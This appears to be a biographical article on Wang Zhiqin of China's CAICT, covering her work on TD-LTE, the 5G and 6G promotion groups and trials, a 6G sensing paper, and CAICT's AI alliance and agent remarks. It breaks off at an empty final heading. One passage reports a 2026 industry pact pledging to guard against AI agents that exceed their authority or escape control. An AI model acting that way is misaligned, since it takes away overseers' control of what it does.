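# Wang Zhiqin: her career from mobile phone standards to artificial intelligence at China's CAICT

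## CAICT and Wang's work on China's 3G and 4G standards, to 2013

Wang Zhiqin (王志勤) is a Chinese telecommunications engineer and a vice president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). She worked on the country's 3G, 4G and 5G mobile standards, has chaired the national group that promotes 5G, and chairs its 6G counterpart. CAICT now also works on artificial intelligence, but her own work has mostly been in mobile radio.

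### The institute

CAICT studies telecommunications markets and policy, drafts technical standards and tests equipment in its own laboratories. These standards are agreed specifications that let equipment from different makers work together, or let a laboratory test all of it in the same way.

Staff biographies from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio spectrum, describe some of the institute's jobs. ITU's *Li Shan*, from 2005, describes an analyst who follows regulators, network operators and equipment suppliers around the world. Qi Shuguang joined the institute in 2007 to research energy use in telecoms and moved into standards two years later, according to ITU's *QI Shuguang*. A later profile, ITU's *Qi Shuguang*, lists her as a vice chief engineer in the institute's testing laboratories. In December 2012, Digitimes' *TD-LTE* news page carried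 a report that five of nine chip designers had failed the institute's tests of 4G chips.

The institute has had several names. In 2005 it was the China Academy of Telecom Research, under the Ministry of Information Industry. MIIT replaced that ministry in 2008 and inherited the academy, whose English abbreviation was CATR. The present name came into use some time between 2013, when Qi's ITU biography still had her at CATR, and January 2017, when Economic Daily (2017) described the engineer Cao Shumin as a former president of CAICT. Older specialised institutes stand behind CATR, among them the Research Institute of Telecommunications Transmission (RITT). Zemin Yang, the subject of ITU's *Mr Zemin Yang*, rose from engineer to vice director of RITT and then became vice president and president of CATR. (CATR is not CATT, the China Academy of Telecommunications Technology, which belongs with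 the equipment maker Datang and comes into the story below.)

CAICT's staff also do the ministry's work. According to ITU's *WANG JIAN*, the deputy director of CAICT's international department also heads the general office of the secretariat for MIIT's ITU committee. Another deputy director there, according to ITU's *WANG Yapeng*, is responsible for ITU activities in China and lists the employer as "CAICT of MIIT". CAICT is about as close to the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA), which writes Chinese telecoms standards, as it is to the ministry. Yang went from president of CATR to secretary-general of CCSA, and stayed on at CATR as a counsellor.

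### Education and early posts

*Sensing as a Service in 6G Perceptive Networks* by Dong, Liu and colleagues (2022), which Wang co-wrote, includes her biography at the end. The offices it lists, including the chairs of both promotion groups, leave little doubt that this is the same Wang Zhiqin. Besides the vice presidency, it says that she is a professor-level senior engineer, chairs CCSA's wireless committee, directs a similar committee at the China Institute of Communications, and has more than 60 papers and over 20 patents.

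Wang's author note does not list her university, her degree, the year she joined the institute, any post before the vice presidency or the date of that appointment, and no reliable source supplies these details. All five of her co-authors list their universities and degrees in their notes. Yang rose through RITT and CATR, but nothing shows that Wang took the same route.

### How a mobile standard comes about

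Several bodies work together to make a mobile standard. The ITU first sets the requirements for a new generation. For 4G, ITU (2012) put the target speeds at 100 megabits per second for fast-moving users and 1 gigabit per second for nearly stationary users. Companies and national bodies then submit candidate technologies, and the ITU has these evaluated and seeks consensus on them. In January 2012, it recommended LTE-Advanced and WirelessMAN-Advanced as the radio systems for 4G.

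The ITU sets requirements, but building a phone also needs detailed specifications. These come from 3GPP, an international partnership of standards bodies, where engineers bring written contributions to meetings and work them into numbered releases over several years. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of TDD-Based Mobile Communication Systems* (Chen and Sun, 2015), 3GPP approved a first study of what became LTE in December 2004 and completed the first specification, Release 8, in December 2008. LTE-Advanced followed in Release 10, in March 2011.

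In each country, the regulator then has to find frequencies, and laboratories have to check that one maker's phones connect to another maker's base stations.

China organised its own standards work around this process, as CCSA (2012) described in a set of slides. MIIT ran a working group on TD-LTE, the Chinese-backed form of 4G, with more than 50 members from operators, manufacturers, research institutes and universities. Chinese participants held a preparatory meeting before 3GPP sessions. CCSA's wireless committee then took what 3GPP had agreed and wrote Chinese specifications and test methods for base stations and core networks, based on Release 9. By CCSA's count, Chinese organisations submitted 45% of the contributions on TD-LTE, though this figure does not measure how much of the text 3GPP accepted.

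Wang was chair of the wireless committee by 2022. In 2012 the committee had 101 members and observers and more than 400 work items under way each year. Her biography doesn't include the date she became chair, so it is unclear whether she already led the committee then.

### TD-SCDMA and taking turns on one band

A mobile system has to separate the signals a phone sends from those it receives. Usually each direction gets its own frequency band, which is called frequency-division duplexing (FDD). All the main 1G and 2G cellular systems used FDD. In time-division duplexing (TDD), the phone and the base station take turns transmitting on a single band.

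In TD-LTE, the turns follow a fixed pattern within a 10-millisecond frame, which is divided into ten subframes of one millisecond each. One such pattern is download, switch, upload, download, download, repeated once. This gives each frame six subframes for downloading, two for uploading and two for switching.

The switching subframes exist because radio signals take time to travel. Each one contains the end of the download, then a silence (the guard period), then a short transmission from the phones. A phone 15 kilometres from the base station receives the end of the download about 0.05 milliseconds late, and its reply takes another 0.05 milliseconds to get back. So at least 0.1 milliseconds must pass after the base station stops sending before it can receive that phone's signal. The change from uploading back to downloading needs no separate subframe, because the base station can have phones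 transmit slightly early.

A pattern of six download subframes to two upload subframes suits people who mostly download. An operator can also reverse this without new spectrum. Chen and Sun count this flexibility among the main attractions of TDD. Another is that a single free band is easier to find than a matching pair. Because both directions share a frequency, a base station can also measure a phone's upload signal and work out from it how the download signal will travel, which helps it aim its antennas.

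There are also drawbacks. Neighbouring base stations have to be closely synchronised, or one station's download will drown out the uploads another is receiving. Data sometimes has to wait its turn, which adds delay, and coverage tends to be smaller because each side transmits only part of the time. Chen and Sun judge these drawbacks manageable in ordinary urban and suburban networks, but they worked for CATT and Datang, which had a large stake in that conclusion.

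CATT and Datang submitted TD-SCDMA, a 3G system using TDD, to the ITU in 1998 on behalf of the Chinese government. The ITU approved it in May 2000 and 3GPP adopted it in 2001. The system appealed to China because European firms such as Ericsson and Nokia, along with Qualcomm of the United States, had been the main contributors to the 2G standards and led the rival 3G systems, WCDMA and CDMA2000. TD-SCDMA gave a Chinese developer its own international standard for the first time.

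TD-SCDMA was at best a mixed commercial success. China Mobile launched it in 2009, and by the end of 2010 it had 20.7 million users, 44% of China's 3G market, according to MIIT figures in China Daily (2011). One of the newspaper's interviewees thought the number of users was greatly exaggerated because few of them used the data service. Handset shipments give this doubt some support. In the first half of 2012, according to CCSA figures, China Mobile had the largest share of 3G subscribers (38%), but TD-SCDMA phones made up 13% of all handset shipments, compared with 27% for WCDMA and 14% for CDMA2000.

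In 2017, Cao Shumin told Economic Daily that the products had been low-end and the industry behind them weak, and that only China had used the system, which left it on the margins.

### The choice of TD-LTE

Despite that verdict, China chose time-division duplexing (TDD) again for 4G. FDD was the mainstream, and European companies had long dominated it, which Cao gave as a reason to avoid it. She argued that China was more likely to make a breakthrough in TDD than in FDD, where others were far ahead. China had almost ten years of experience with TD-SCDMA, TDD had potential advantages in its use of spectrum, and other countries with strong mobile industries considered it too hard. Cao was a leading participant explaining the decision after it had turned out well, but her reasoning fits what officials were doing at the time.

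3GPP wrote the FDD and TDD forms of LTE as two modes of one family of specifications. The important difference from 3G was that the Chinese-backed form, TD-LTE, could therefore share in a worldwide market for chips and equipment. TD-LTE also allowed a smooth transition from TD-SCDMA networks, which mattered to China Mobile.

The state funded both technologies. MIIT's 2009 call for proposals under the national mobile research programme had separate funding lines for improving TD-SCDMA, for LTE and for the ITU's 4G requirements. In June 2012 Zhang Xiaoqiang, a deputy head of the state planning commission, promised more research on chips, handsets and test instruments, as well as larger trials and faster commercial use. Beijing Review (2012), which reported his speech, put the rival FDD form at four-fifths of the global LTE market.

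CATR's clearest role was in testing. CCSA described four years of trials, which started with prototypes in 2009 and moved from the laboratory into the field. The test platform covered 52 square kilometres, with 15 separate networks and more than 100 base stations at two sites, Huairou and Shunyi. Over 4,000 engineers from CATR and the three Chinese operators ran more than 50,000 test cases, following 93 specifications written for the tests. Ten network equipment makers and 13 chipset makers took part. Much of the effort went into testing one company's handset chips with another's base stations, where a young standard with few suppliers is most likely to fail.

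China also set aside the band from 2570 to 2620 megahertz for the trials. The timeline in 3GPP's *TD-LTE's Requirements on Future Standardization* starts with a trial of over 1,000 base stations in six cities, followed by a pre-commercial stage with 20,000 in 13 cities and commercial operation with 200,000 in major cities in 2013. TD-LTE spread further abroad than TD-SCDMA had. By the end of 2014, according to Chen and Sun, operators including Sprint in the United States and Softbank in Japan had opened 44 commercial TD-LTE networks.

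### Wang's part, and her awards

Wang's biography credits her with contributing to the "design, standardization, and development" of TD-SCDMA, TD-LTE and 5G, but names no specification, trial or 3GPP proposal that she worked on. Authors normally supply such biographies themselves, so this is her own summary of her work.

Chen and Sun name CATT and Datang as the key contributors to TD-SCDMA, and add China Mobile, Huawei and ZTE for TD-LTE. They do not name CATR for either standard. CATR's known work was in testing, national specifications and coordination, so Wang, as one of its engineers, probably contributed there. That is an inference from her employer, and it does not distinguish her work from her colleagues'.

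The best-documented award is the 2016 Grand Prize of the National Award for Scientific and Technological Progress. It is the top grade of the Progress Award, though Dong and colleagues call it, not quite accurately, "the highest Prize in China". In the State Council decision of 2 January 2017, as printed by Kankan News (2017), the country's highest science and technology award is separate and went that year to the physicist Zhao Zhongxian and the pharmacologist Tu Youyou.

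Her biography does not name the winning project either, but there were only two Grand Prizes that year, and hers was almost certainly the one for "Key technologies and applications of the fourth-generation mobile communication system (TD-LTE)", a project by China Mobile and 14 other organisations. The other went to the satellite navigation system Beidou, according to the Xinhua reporters Hu and Bai (2017).

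Without the full list of winners, it is unconfirmed whether Wang Zhiqin was named individually. The list was long, and Tsinghua University's record of its prizes puts its professor Zhou Shidong 41st on the TD-LTE project. Wang Zhiqin was not among the first three, because only two of them were women, and Hu and Bai identify those two as Cao Shumin and Wang Xiaoyun, who is a different person. The biography presents the prize as recognition of "her achievements", so she was probably named further down the list, but her only connection to the prize may have been her institute's share in the project.

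She has also received a First Prize of the same national award, two Second Prizes, a National Innovation Award and several ministerial awards. Her biography doesn't give the year or project for any of them, so linking one to TD-SCDMA would be a guess.

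## Leading the 5G and 6G promotion groups, 2013 to 2026

### The 5G group and its members

In February 2013 China's MIIT, National Development and Reform Commission and Ministry of Science and Technology founded the IMT-2020 (5G) Promotion Group to coordinate research on 5G, which the ITU calls IMT-2020. They built it on China's existing 4G promotion group, according to *IMT-2020 PG* by NGMN, an alliance of mobile operators. The new group could plan, test and make proposals, but 3GPP and, inside China, CCSA still issued the standards.

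The IMT-2020 (5G) Promotion Group had more than 50 members by October 2015, including the main Chinese operators, equipment makers, universities and research institutes, according to its *5G Standard Research Status in China* (2015). It had eight working groups under an expert committee. Four covered requirements, spectrum, radio technology and network technology. Three followed the ITU, 3GPP and the engineers' association IEEE, and one dealt with intellectual property. The Promotion Group had added a working group for international cooperation by November 2016. In 2017 it added two more, one to run the 5G trials and one for C-V2X, which uses mobile technology to connect vehicles with each other and with the network.

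Foreign companies took part too, including Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung, the Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo, and the chipmakers Qualcomm and Intel (RCR Wireless, 2017). The group also signed cooperation agreements with its counterparts in Europe, South Korea and Japan.

### From speaker to chair

Wang was speaking for the group abroad within a year of its founding. The ITU lists her *IMT-2020 (5G)* (2014) among the presentations at a workshop in Ho Chi Minh City on 12 February 2014. Cao Shumin, then also president of CAICT, chaired the group at the time of the early trials, and Boao Forum for Asia's *CAO Shumin* (2016) still listed Cao in both posts in March 2016. That September, China Daily's *China expected to popularize 5G network in 2022-2023* (2016) called Wang "one of the leaders of the group". In May 2017 Wang gave a keynote in Tokyo as the group's vice chair.

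The earliest report of her as head of the group is *5G devices set to mature soon* (Ma, 2018), from March 2018. She therefore took over at some point in the ten months after the Tokyo speech. Cao had left the CAICT presidency by January 2017, so someone else may have chaired the group between them.

Her appointment as a CAICT vice president is harder to date. The earliest report found that gives her that title is *China Will Commercialize 5G by 2020* (Tang, 2017), from December 2017. The September 2016 interview introduced her only as "an expert" with the institute, but this is weak evidence that she had not yet been promoted, because Ma's article also introduced her as a ministry expert before giving her two titles.

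Most surviving evidence of her work in the group before 2018 comes from talks and interviews in which she explained the group's plans and reported its results. How much she decided inside the group is unknown.

### The October 2015 proposal to 3GPP

The group presented its ideas for the 5G standard to 3GPP in slides dated 20 October 2015. The slides name the group as author, and only the file name points to Wang, so she may have presented them, written them or both. (One slide has the title "5G AI Technical Framework". "AI" there stands for air interface, the radio link between a phone and a base station, and has nothing to do with artificial intelligence.)

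The main proposal was a new radio design that did not have to be compatible with 4G. Backward compatibility would have forced 5G to keep 4G's signal structure, but the group wanted one framework flexible enough for fast downloads, huge numbers of cheap sensors and links with almost no delay. Engineers would set the length of a transmission slot, the waveform and the error-correcting code to suit each use. The new radio would still work closely with 4G networks as they developed.

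The group wanted 3GPP to start with frequencies below 6 gigahertz (GHz). It expected factories, vehicles and other industrial users to rely mainly on these bands, and the ITU's radio conference in late 2015 was about to identify more of them for mobile use. Higher bands would have to wait until the 2019 conference. Engineers also lacked an agreed model of how high-frequency signals travel to a phone, which they needed to design the radio link properly.

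The specifications would then come in two stages. Release 15 would contain an initial 5G system, good enough for mobile broadband and connected devices, and Release 16 would meet all the ITU's requirements. The dates held up well:

| Step | Plan in October 2015 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3GPP studies begin | March 2016 | March 2016 |
| Release 15, initial 5G | September 2018 | June 2018 |
| Release 16, full 5G | December 2019 | July 2020 |
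| Commercial 5G in China | 2020 | Licences in June 2019, launch in November 2019 |

By September 2016 Wang expected the first version in June 2018. A year later her CAICT colleague Wan (2017), in *China’s development towards IMT-2020*, gave the same month for Release 15 and kept December 2019 for Release 16. China issued its licences early even by Wang's later forecast. In March 2018 she told Ma that the ministry would most likely issue them between the second half of 2019 and the first half of 2020.

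3GPP made a clean break with 4G's radio design and developed the standard in two stages, as the Chinese slides had proposed. But it included the high bands in Release 15 rather than leaving them for later. Many companies outside China also wanted a new radio and a phased standard, so the overlap is poor evidence of how much the slides influenced 3GPP.

### Low bands for coverage, high bands for capacity

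Radio signals at higher frequencies fade faster with distance and pass less easily through walls, but the high bands have much more unused spectrum, which allows wider channels that carry more data. Wang's *Work Together for 5G* (2017), a presentation for the mobile industry association GSMA, assigned the bands different roles on this basis. Bands below 6 GHz could serve every setting she listed, including the countryside, fast-moving users and connected machines. Bands above 6 GHz suited only indoor hotspots and dense city districts, where they would add capacity and could also carry traffic between base stations in place of a cable.

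China centred its low-band plans around 3.5 GHz. Wang's slides compared this with plans in Japan, South Korea, the European Union and the United States, and marked 3.4 to 3.6 GHz as aligned worldwide, so manufacturers could sell much the same equipment everywhere. For the high bands, the promotion group concentrated on 26 and 40 GHz.

Satellites already used parts of these bands. The group studied whether 5G would interfere with inter-satellite links, Earth observation and fixed satellite services at 26 GHz, and with fixed satellite services at 40 GHz. MIIT faced the same problem at lower frequencies. According to *中国5G的进展* (2017), a set of ministry slides on China's progress in 5G, MIIT's June 2017 draft plan limited 5G to indoor use in principle between 3.3 and 3.4 GHz and barred it from interfering with satellites between 3.4 and 3.6 GHz. Radio astronomy had priority at the top of another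 band, near 5 GHz.

The same slides include trial results for both low and high bands. On a low band, a base station sent a combined 11.78 gigabits per second to 12 devices over a channel 200 megahertz wide. At 26 GHz, the peak was 21.8 gigabits per second over 800 megahertz. The high band was faster because its channel was four times as wide, although it carried less than half as much data per hertz.

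### The 5G trials

China began testing 5G more than two years before the standard was ready. In 2016, the Chinese equipment maker ZTE described them as the world's first 5G tests "guided and planned by the government". MIIT led the tests and the promotion group carried them out. The plan was for three stages of technology trials up to 2018, then product trials from 2018 to 2020.

The first stage, from January to September 2016, tested separate techniques from seven companies. Wang's name again appears only in the file name of the slides that report the results, *Activities of IMT-2020 (5G) Promotion Group* (2016). One technique was massive MIMO, in which a base station uses a large array of antennas to send different data to several users at once. It raised a cell's maximum capacity to more than eight times that of sending two streams to one user. New ways for many devices to share a channel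 tripled the number of possible connections and raised average throughput by 72% to 88%.

A third set of tests covered polar codes, an error-correcting method that Huawei promoted. The transmitter adds redundant bits that the receiver uses to correct errors. The slides list a gain of 0.45 to 0.9 decibels, which means a receiver could cope with a signal roughly 10% to 19% weaker, but they don't include the method used for comparison. On the network side, engineers tested network slicing, which divides one physical network into several virtual ones, and edge computing, which moves processing closer to the user to reduce delay.

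In the second stage, companies had to combine such techniques into complete designs and test them on the same frequencies, to the same specifications. The tests took place in Huairou, the Beijing district that had also hosted the 4G trials, where 30 base station sites were planned. Huawei, ZTE, Datang, Ericsson, Samsung and Nokia's Shanghai joint venture took part. The ITU had set a target for each scenario. For links that must react quickly, the radio delay had to be under 1 millisecond, and the best result was 0.4. For connected sensors, the target was a million connections per square kilometre, and the ministry reported more than 50 million in its slides. These results came from prototypes, mostly with a single base station, whereas a working network has to share its capacity among neighbouring cells that interfere with each other. The ministry was also reporting on its own programme.

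The third stage tested whole systems, and MIIT started it ahead of schedule in late 2017. According to RCR Wireless' *China speeds up 5G roadmap with new R&D phase*, the aim was to have pre-commercial products ready when the first standard came out. Companies now tested two forms of 5G against 3GPP's own text. Non-standalone 5G adds new base stations to a 4G core network, which is quicker to build. Standalone 5G also has a new core, which allows full use of functions such as slicing.

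环球网 (2018), the website of the Global Times, reported from company information that ZTE had finished its non-standalone tests at 3.5 GHz in August 2018, with a peak speed of almost 10 gigabits per second per cell. In September, Huawei (2018) announced that it had finished the non-standalone tests and the standalone functional tests. Days later, Tomás (2018), in *China completes third phase of national 5G trial program*, reported that the 5G promotion group had finished the non-standalone part.

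Wang told Ma that China Mobile and China Telecom preferred to build standalone networks from the start, while companies in the United States and South Korea were building non-standalone ones. She warned that a 5G base station would cost at least 1.5 times as much as a 4G one, but she thought demand from other industries would persuade the operators to invest anyway.

### The 6G group

MIIT set up the IMT-2030 (6G) Promotion Group in June 2019, the same month it issued the 5G licences. Wang was its chair by 2022, according to her biography in the paper by Dong and colleagues, but the date of her appointment is not public. She was still chair on 24 November 2026, when she reported on the year's work at the group's annual conference in Shanghai, according to *2026年6G发展大会在沪开幕* (2026) from 上海科技, the city's science and technology service. She also read out an industry declaration there on principles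 for developing 6G, including its integration with artificial intelligence.

The 6G trials follow the 5G pattern closely. The first stage tested separate techniques, the second tests complete designs and produces prototypes, and the third will test networks of pre-commercial equipment. MIIT announced in November 2025 that the first stage was complete. 崔 (2025) reports in *我国完成第一阶段6G技术试验* that this stage had yielded a reserve of more than 300 key technologies, and that the promotion group had brought together over a hundred organisations from China and abroad. The figure of 300 is the ministry's own count and does not show how many of the technologies will be included in a standard.

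By January 2026 the second stage had begun. Du Ying, deputy head of CAICT's wireless research institute, said that 18 companies, including Ericsson and Nokia, had been closely involved in the trials, according to *已明确技术方向,将研发原型样机,中国6G技术开启第二阶段征程*.

Ma (2026) reported in *Nation OKs real-world 6G trials* that in May MIIT granted the group trial spectrum in the 6 GHz band. The group then began to build an outdoor test site, again at Huairou. By November the site could handle some typical 6G uses, and 15 Chinese and foreign participants had joined that year's tests. The tests covered fast links for immersive video, the use of AI in the radio network, sensing, satellite connections and network design.

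MIIT is also involving local governments, and eight provinces and cities formally started pilot programmes at the November conference. An early experiment by China Telecom cut the time needed to switch between ground and satellite networks from over 300 milliseconds to 26. MIIT plans to have a set of home-grown 6G designs by 2029, as 朱, 孙 and colleagues (2026) described in June in *从实验室走向系统验证 我国6G发展进入新阶段*.

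At a briefing before the conference, Wang said she expected the first international 6G standard in the first half of 2029 and the conditions for commercial use to be in place around 2030, according to the Shanghai science commission's transcript (上海市科委, *2026年6G发展大会有哪些新亮点和新成果*, 2026). The international work was at an early formal stage by then. An ITU working party had agreed on performance requirements in February 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *IMT-2030 (“6G”) Minimum Technology Performance Requirements for Radio Interface Technologies* (2026), and its parent group was due to approve them in December. GSMA's *6G Progress Report* (2026) reported that 3GPP had approved its first official 6G work item.

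### A network that also senses

Sensing is one of the main new functions planned for 6G. A base station already sends out radio waves. If it also picks up their echoes, it can work like a radar and detect a drone or a pedestrian who carries no phone. Wang and five co-authors studied this idea in *Sensing as a Service in 6G Perceptive Networks*, the paper that includes her biography.

Both jobs draw on the same power and bandwidth. Dong and colleagues treated how the base station should divide them as an optimisation problem, with the goal of making detection as good as possible while keeping the total data rate above a required minimum. In one version, which they call fairness, the goal is to make detection as good as possible for the target that is hardest to detect.

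They then simulated a single base station with 40 watts of power and 100 megahertz of bandwidth. It served five objects between 100 and 120 metres away: two that it only had to detect, two that only needed data, and one, such as a connected car, that needed both. Every object received at least 4 watts.

Up to a required data rate of about 4.4 bits per second per hertz, or roughly 440 megabits per second in total, the minimum power was enough to deliver the data, so all three targets kept the same probability of being detected. Beyond that point the base station had to take power away from sensing, and detection got worse for all three equally. Above 4.68 bits per second per hertz, detection of the nearer sensing-only target stayed level because it was already down to its 4 watts, while detection of the other sensing-only target continued to get worse. Detection of the connected car improved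 because the extra power that carried its data also produced a stronger echo.

In another simulation, on locating objects, the system could meet a data requirement of at most 5.88 bits per second per hertz when everyone got an equal share of bandwidth, but could reach 7.68 with a better initial division.

The model is simple, with one cell, no interference between users and, in the detection test, perfectly aimed beams, so the thresholds would be different in a real network. Wang shares credit for the result with five co-authors. She and Kaifeng Han worked at CAICT, and the other four worked at universities. She was one of two corresponding authors, but the paper does not specify each author's contribution.

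### State coordination and international agreement

Critics of China's part in telecom standards usually object that the state organises so much of it. MIIT helped found the 5G group, directed its trials and grants the spectrum, and the state owns the big operators that buy the equipment. Companies that depend on the government might support each other's proposals in 3GPP as a matter of policy, even where a foreign design is better. Foreign suppliers that want Chinese orders also have good reason to join trials that use specifications a Chinese state body helped write.

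By 2022 Wang was a vice president of the ministry's testing institute while also chairing both promotion groups and CCSA's wireless committee. Chinese companies join 3GPP through CCSA.

She has presented China's influence on standards as an achievement. In December 2017 she said that China held more than 30 key positions and 23% of the voting rights, supplied 30% of the papers and led 40% of the projects. Tang's English report says these figures refer to the International Organization for Standardization, but this is probably a mistranslation, since 3GPP was writing the 5G standard. A year earlier, in a Xinhua interview reposted by the education company New Oriental, she said she hoped China could be one of the "dominant players" and also called for a single global standard.

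No country can pass a 3GPP standard alone. The engineers normally work by consensus, and if they vote, a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast. A bloc with 23% could delay a decision, and perhaps block one if enough others abstained, but it would need many foreign allies to get its own technology adopted.

The fate of the techniques from the first trial stage supports this reply. In late 2016, 3GPP chose polar codes only for 5G's control signals and gave the much larger job of carrying users' data to LDPC, a rival code with strong support from Qualcomm. The new methods of sharing a channel, which had tripled connections in the trials, did not make it into the 5G standard. Chinese companies also did not always vote together. Lenovo supported LDPC in an early round, and in 2018 it had to defend itself against a wave of online anger in China for doing so. That episode also partly supports the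 critics, because a company that expects such anger is less free to vote on technical grounds.

International agreement is a weaker safeguard within China, where MIIT alone decides on spectrum and licences. Foreign companies did take part in the trials, however. At a 5G summit in June 2017, the ministry's Chen Zhaoxiong described them as deeply involved and called internationally adopted standards a worldwide goal, according to USITO's *MIIT Chen Zhaoxiong attends IMT-2025 5G Event* (2017). China also had a commercial reason to want such standards, because TD-SCDMA had left it with a 3G system that nobody else used.

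Wang said in November 2026 that the parties negotiating 6G were still discussing which technical routes to take and had reached only an interim consensus on how much of the existing framework to keep.

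## AI in her work and at CAICT, 2017 to 2026

Wang's best-documented link to artificial intelligence is her work on 6G. At the Shanghai conference on 24 November 2026, she read out a declaration of five principles for how 6G should develop. The first is that 6G and AI will strengthen each other, and that a network will supply data, AI models, computing power and sensing as well as connections.

The other four principles cover energy use, security, international cooperation and profitable services. The only mention of AI safety is half a sentence extending security to privacy and to the AI built into the network.

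News reports presented parts of the declaration as Wang's own words. The headline of 第一财经's *中国信通院王志勤：6G将与AI双向赋能* (2026) attributes the statement about AI to her, but the same words appear in the full text, which 金 (2026) had published that morning in *“全球6G发展理念宣言”发布*. Xinhua's *6G创新发展部省协同试点在上海启动* (樊, 2026) quotes her on what "we" will do for 6G, which also comes from the text. The 6G group issued the declaration jointly with international organisations, industry alliances and companies, and more than 30 of them backed it. Wang presumably agreed with it as the group's chair, but nothing shows that she wrote any of it.

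The idea was also common in the industry by then. In a March 2026 white paper on "Mobile AI", GSMA (2026) had used the same Chinese phrase to describe networks and AI as strengthening each other.

### AI for the network, and the network for AI

AI helps run the network. China has 5.1 million 5G base stations, far more than engineers can watch one by one. China Tower, which runs mobile masts, uses AI to deal with faults early and look for hazards, according to 新华社's *“人工智能+信息通信”如何赋能千行百业* (2026).

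AI can also reduce the amount of data a network has to carry. In a China Telecom demonstration at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, software turned a video into tokens, the small units that AI models process, and a model at the receiving end rebuilt the video from them. The video used 3% of its usual bandwidth and looked almost the same. A demonstration at a trade stand is weak evidence of how the method would work on a busy network.

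The network can also support AI. Suppose a delivery drone has to recognise a cable in its path. Its processor may be too small to run a good vision model, and sending pictures to a distant data centre may take too long. If a nearby base station has AI processors, the drone can send its pictures there instead.

人民邮电报's *工信部印发“人工智能+信息通信”创新发展实施意见* (2026) summarises a plan for both directions that MIIT published in June 2026. By 2028 the ministry wants networks to reach an early form of "high-level" autonomy, with at least 30 valuable uses of AI in telecoms. It also wants operators to try out AI processors in base stations and other equipment close to users, and to make computing power available within one millisecond across at least 75% of metropolitan areas. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so the one-millisecond target rules out sending every request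 to a distant data centre.

The same plan calls for more international standards on AI in 5G and 6G networks. This is close to Wang's field, but it is not known whether she or CAICT helped write the plan.

### Her remarks on AI agents

In early July 2026, Wang also addressed a forum on AI agents at the Global Digital Economy Conference in Beijing. An agent is a program that relies on an AI model to plan and carry out a task, often by using other software or agents.

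According to 祝 (2026), in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*, Wang, speaking as a vice president of CAICT, said that AI was moving from separate breakthroughs to use across whole systems, and that agents from different companies increasingly needed to work together. But she thought the "internet of agents" was only getting started, with its technology, standards and business models all still exploratory. This was a fairly sober view, given that China had published its first set of national standards for connecting agents only weeks before.

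She returned to agents at the press briefing on 4 November. 张 (2026), in *6G研发进入关键窗口期*, quotes her as saying "we think" that connections between agents are an important addition in 6G compared with 5G. Agents might become a major new group of network users. Phones could also change, because people who leave more tasks to an agent need to touch the screen less. The industry had not yet settled on a form for these agent phones. Robots might also become more common, and she thought it worth exploring how they could work with 6G.

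By then, companies had built prototypes of base stations that combine communication with AI, and of a core network for agents. Wang's title at the briefing was again vice president of CAICT, but CAICT and the 6G group were hosting the conference together, so "we" could mean either.

In all these remarks she treated AI mostly as something that a network connects or that helps the network work. She did not discuss how companies should train AI models, test them or make them safe.

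On the day of that briefing, CAICT and 19 other organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a self-regulation pact for AI agents at a separate event in Wuzhen. They promised to assess risks in advance, monitor agents while they run, stop abnormal behaviour, and guard against agents that exceed their authority or escape control. Ao Li, a CAICT vice president, said in *热点回应丨智能体进入“联网时代”？* (崔, 2026) that connections between agents on different platforms were still in technical trials, and recommended a public system for registering agents' identities.

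So at least two of CAICT's vice presidents speak about agents, but its public division of duties doesn't make clear whether either is responsible for AI as a whole.

### The AI alliance and the people who lead it

CAICT works with AI companies mainly through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), which it helped to found in October 2017. The two overlap heavily. On the title slide of *What we do to embrace the Intelligence New Norm*, an early presentation on Chinese AI policy, the engineer Wang Yuntao listed both as his affiliation, with a CAICT email address. (Several people in this part of the story share the surname Wang. On its own, the name here always means Wang Zhiqin.)

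By February 2026 AIIA had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). In 2025 it gained 337 members and published 58 technical specifications and 13 research reports. One of its newer committees, on entertainment, brings together talent agencies, film studios and AI companies to work on questions such as who may use an actor's digital likeness.

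AIIA's best-known work on safety is its AI Safety Commitments of December 2024. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed them at first. They promised to set up teams responsible for safety, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems and support safety research. The commitments have no legal force, so a company that broke them would not be fined, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps its standing with the ministry.

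MIIT also uses the plenary meetings to tell the industry what it wants. Gan Xiaobin, a deputy head of the ministry's science and technology department, spoke at both 2026 plenaries described in press reports. On 3 February he called for progress on AI chips and industrial models, wider use of AI in manufacturing, more international cooperation and stronger self-regulation. At the same meeting, AIIA released the second version of its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of safety tests for large models.

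On 18 August he put more weight on oversight, according to 钛媒体's *工信部甘小斌：加快智能芯片等关键核心技术攻关*. MIIT would start a pilot programme of ethics reviews and set up safety controls for the whole life of an AI system. He also wanted influential "de facto" standards, meaning ones that spread because companies use them. AIIA's specifications could become standards of this kind. (The February meeting was billed as the 16th plenary and the August one as the 18th, so either there was another in between or somebody miscounted.)

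Wang does not appear among the leaders and speakers in SESEC's account of the February meeting, and no source found gives her a post in AIIA. A minor or former post could easily have gone unreported, but other people plainly lead this work:

- Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, set out AIIA's priorities for 2026 at the February plenary.
- Wei Kai heads AIIA's general group and presented its annual report. China Daily (2025) also lists him as director of CAICT's AI institute and co-leader of a World Internet Conference programme on standards.
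- Wang Aihua is a deputy secretary-general of AIIA and a deputy chief engineer at CAICT, according to 财经网's *AIIA智慧文娱委员会成立会在京成功召开* (2026).
- Wu Tongning, a deputy director of the AI institute, hosted the opening of the plenary. At an AI industry conference in October 2026 he explained a government programme for AI service companies, and he gave an interview about China's AI standards to the reporters of *视频｜中国信通院人工智能研究所巫彤宁：AI要落地，标准要先行* (王, 李 and 王, 2026).

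Wang Jiangping, a former vice minister at MIIT, chairs AIIA's strategic committee. Hu Naying of the AI institute, one of the safety specialists below this level, leads the governance group in AIIA's safety committee, according to AI Standards Hub's *Naying Hu*.

Yu is probably also the "Yu of the CAICT" who warned in April 2026, in a report by the World Internet Conference (2026), that users tend to underestimate the safety risks of AI.

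### Who writes the AI standards

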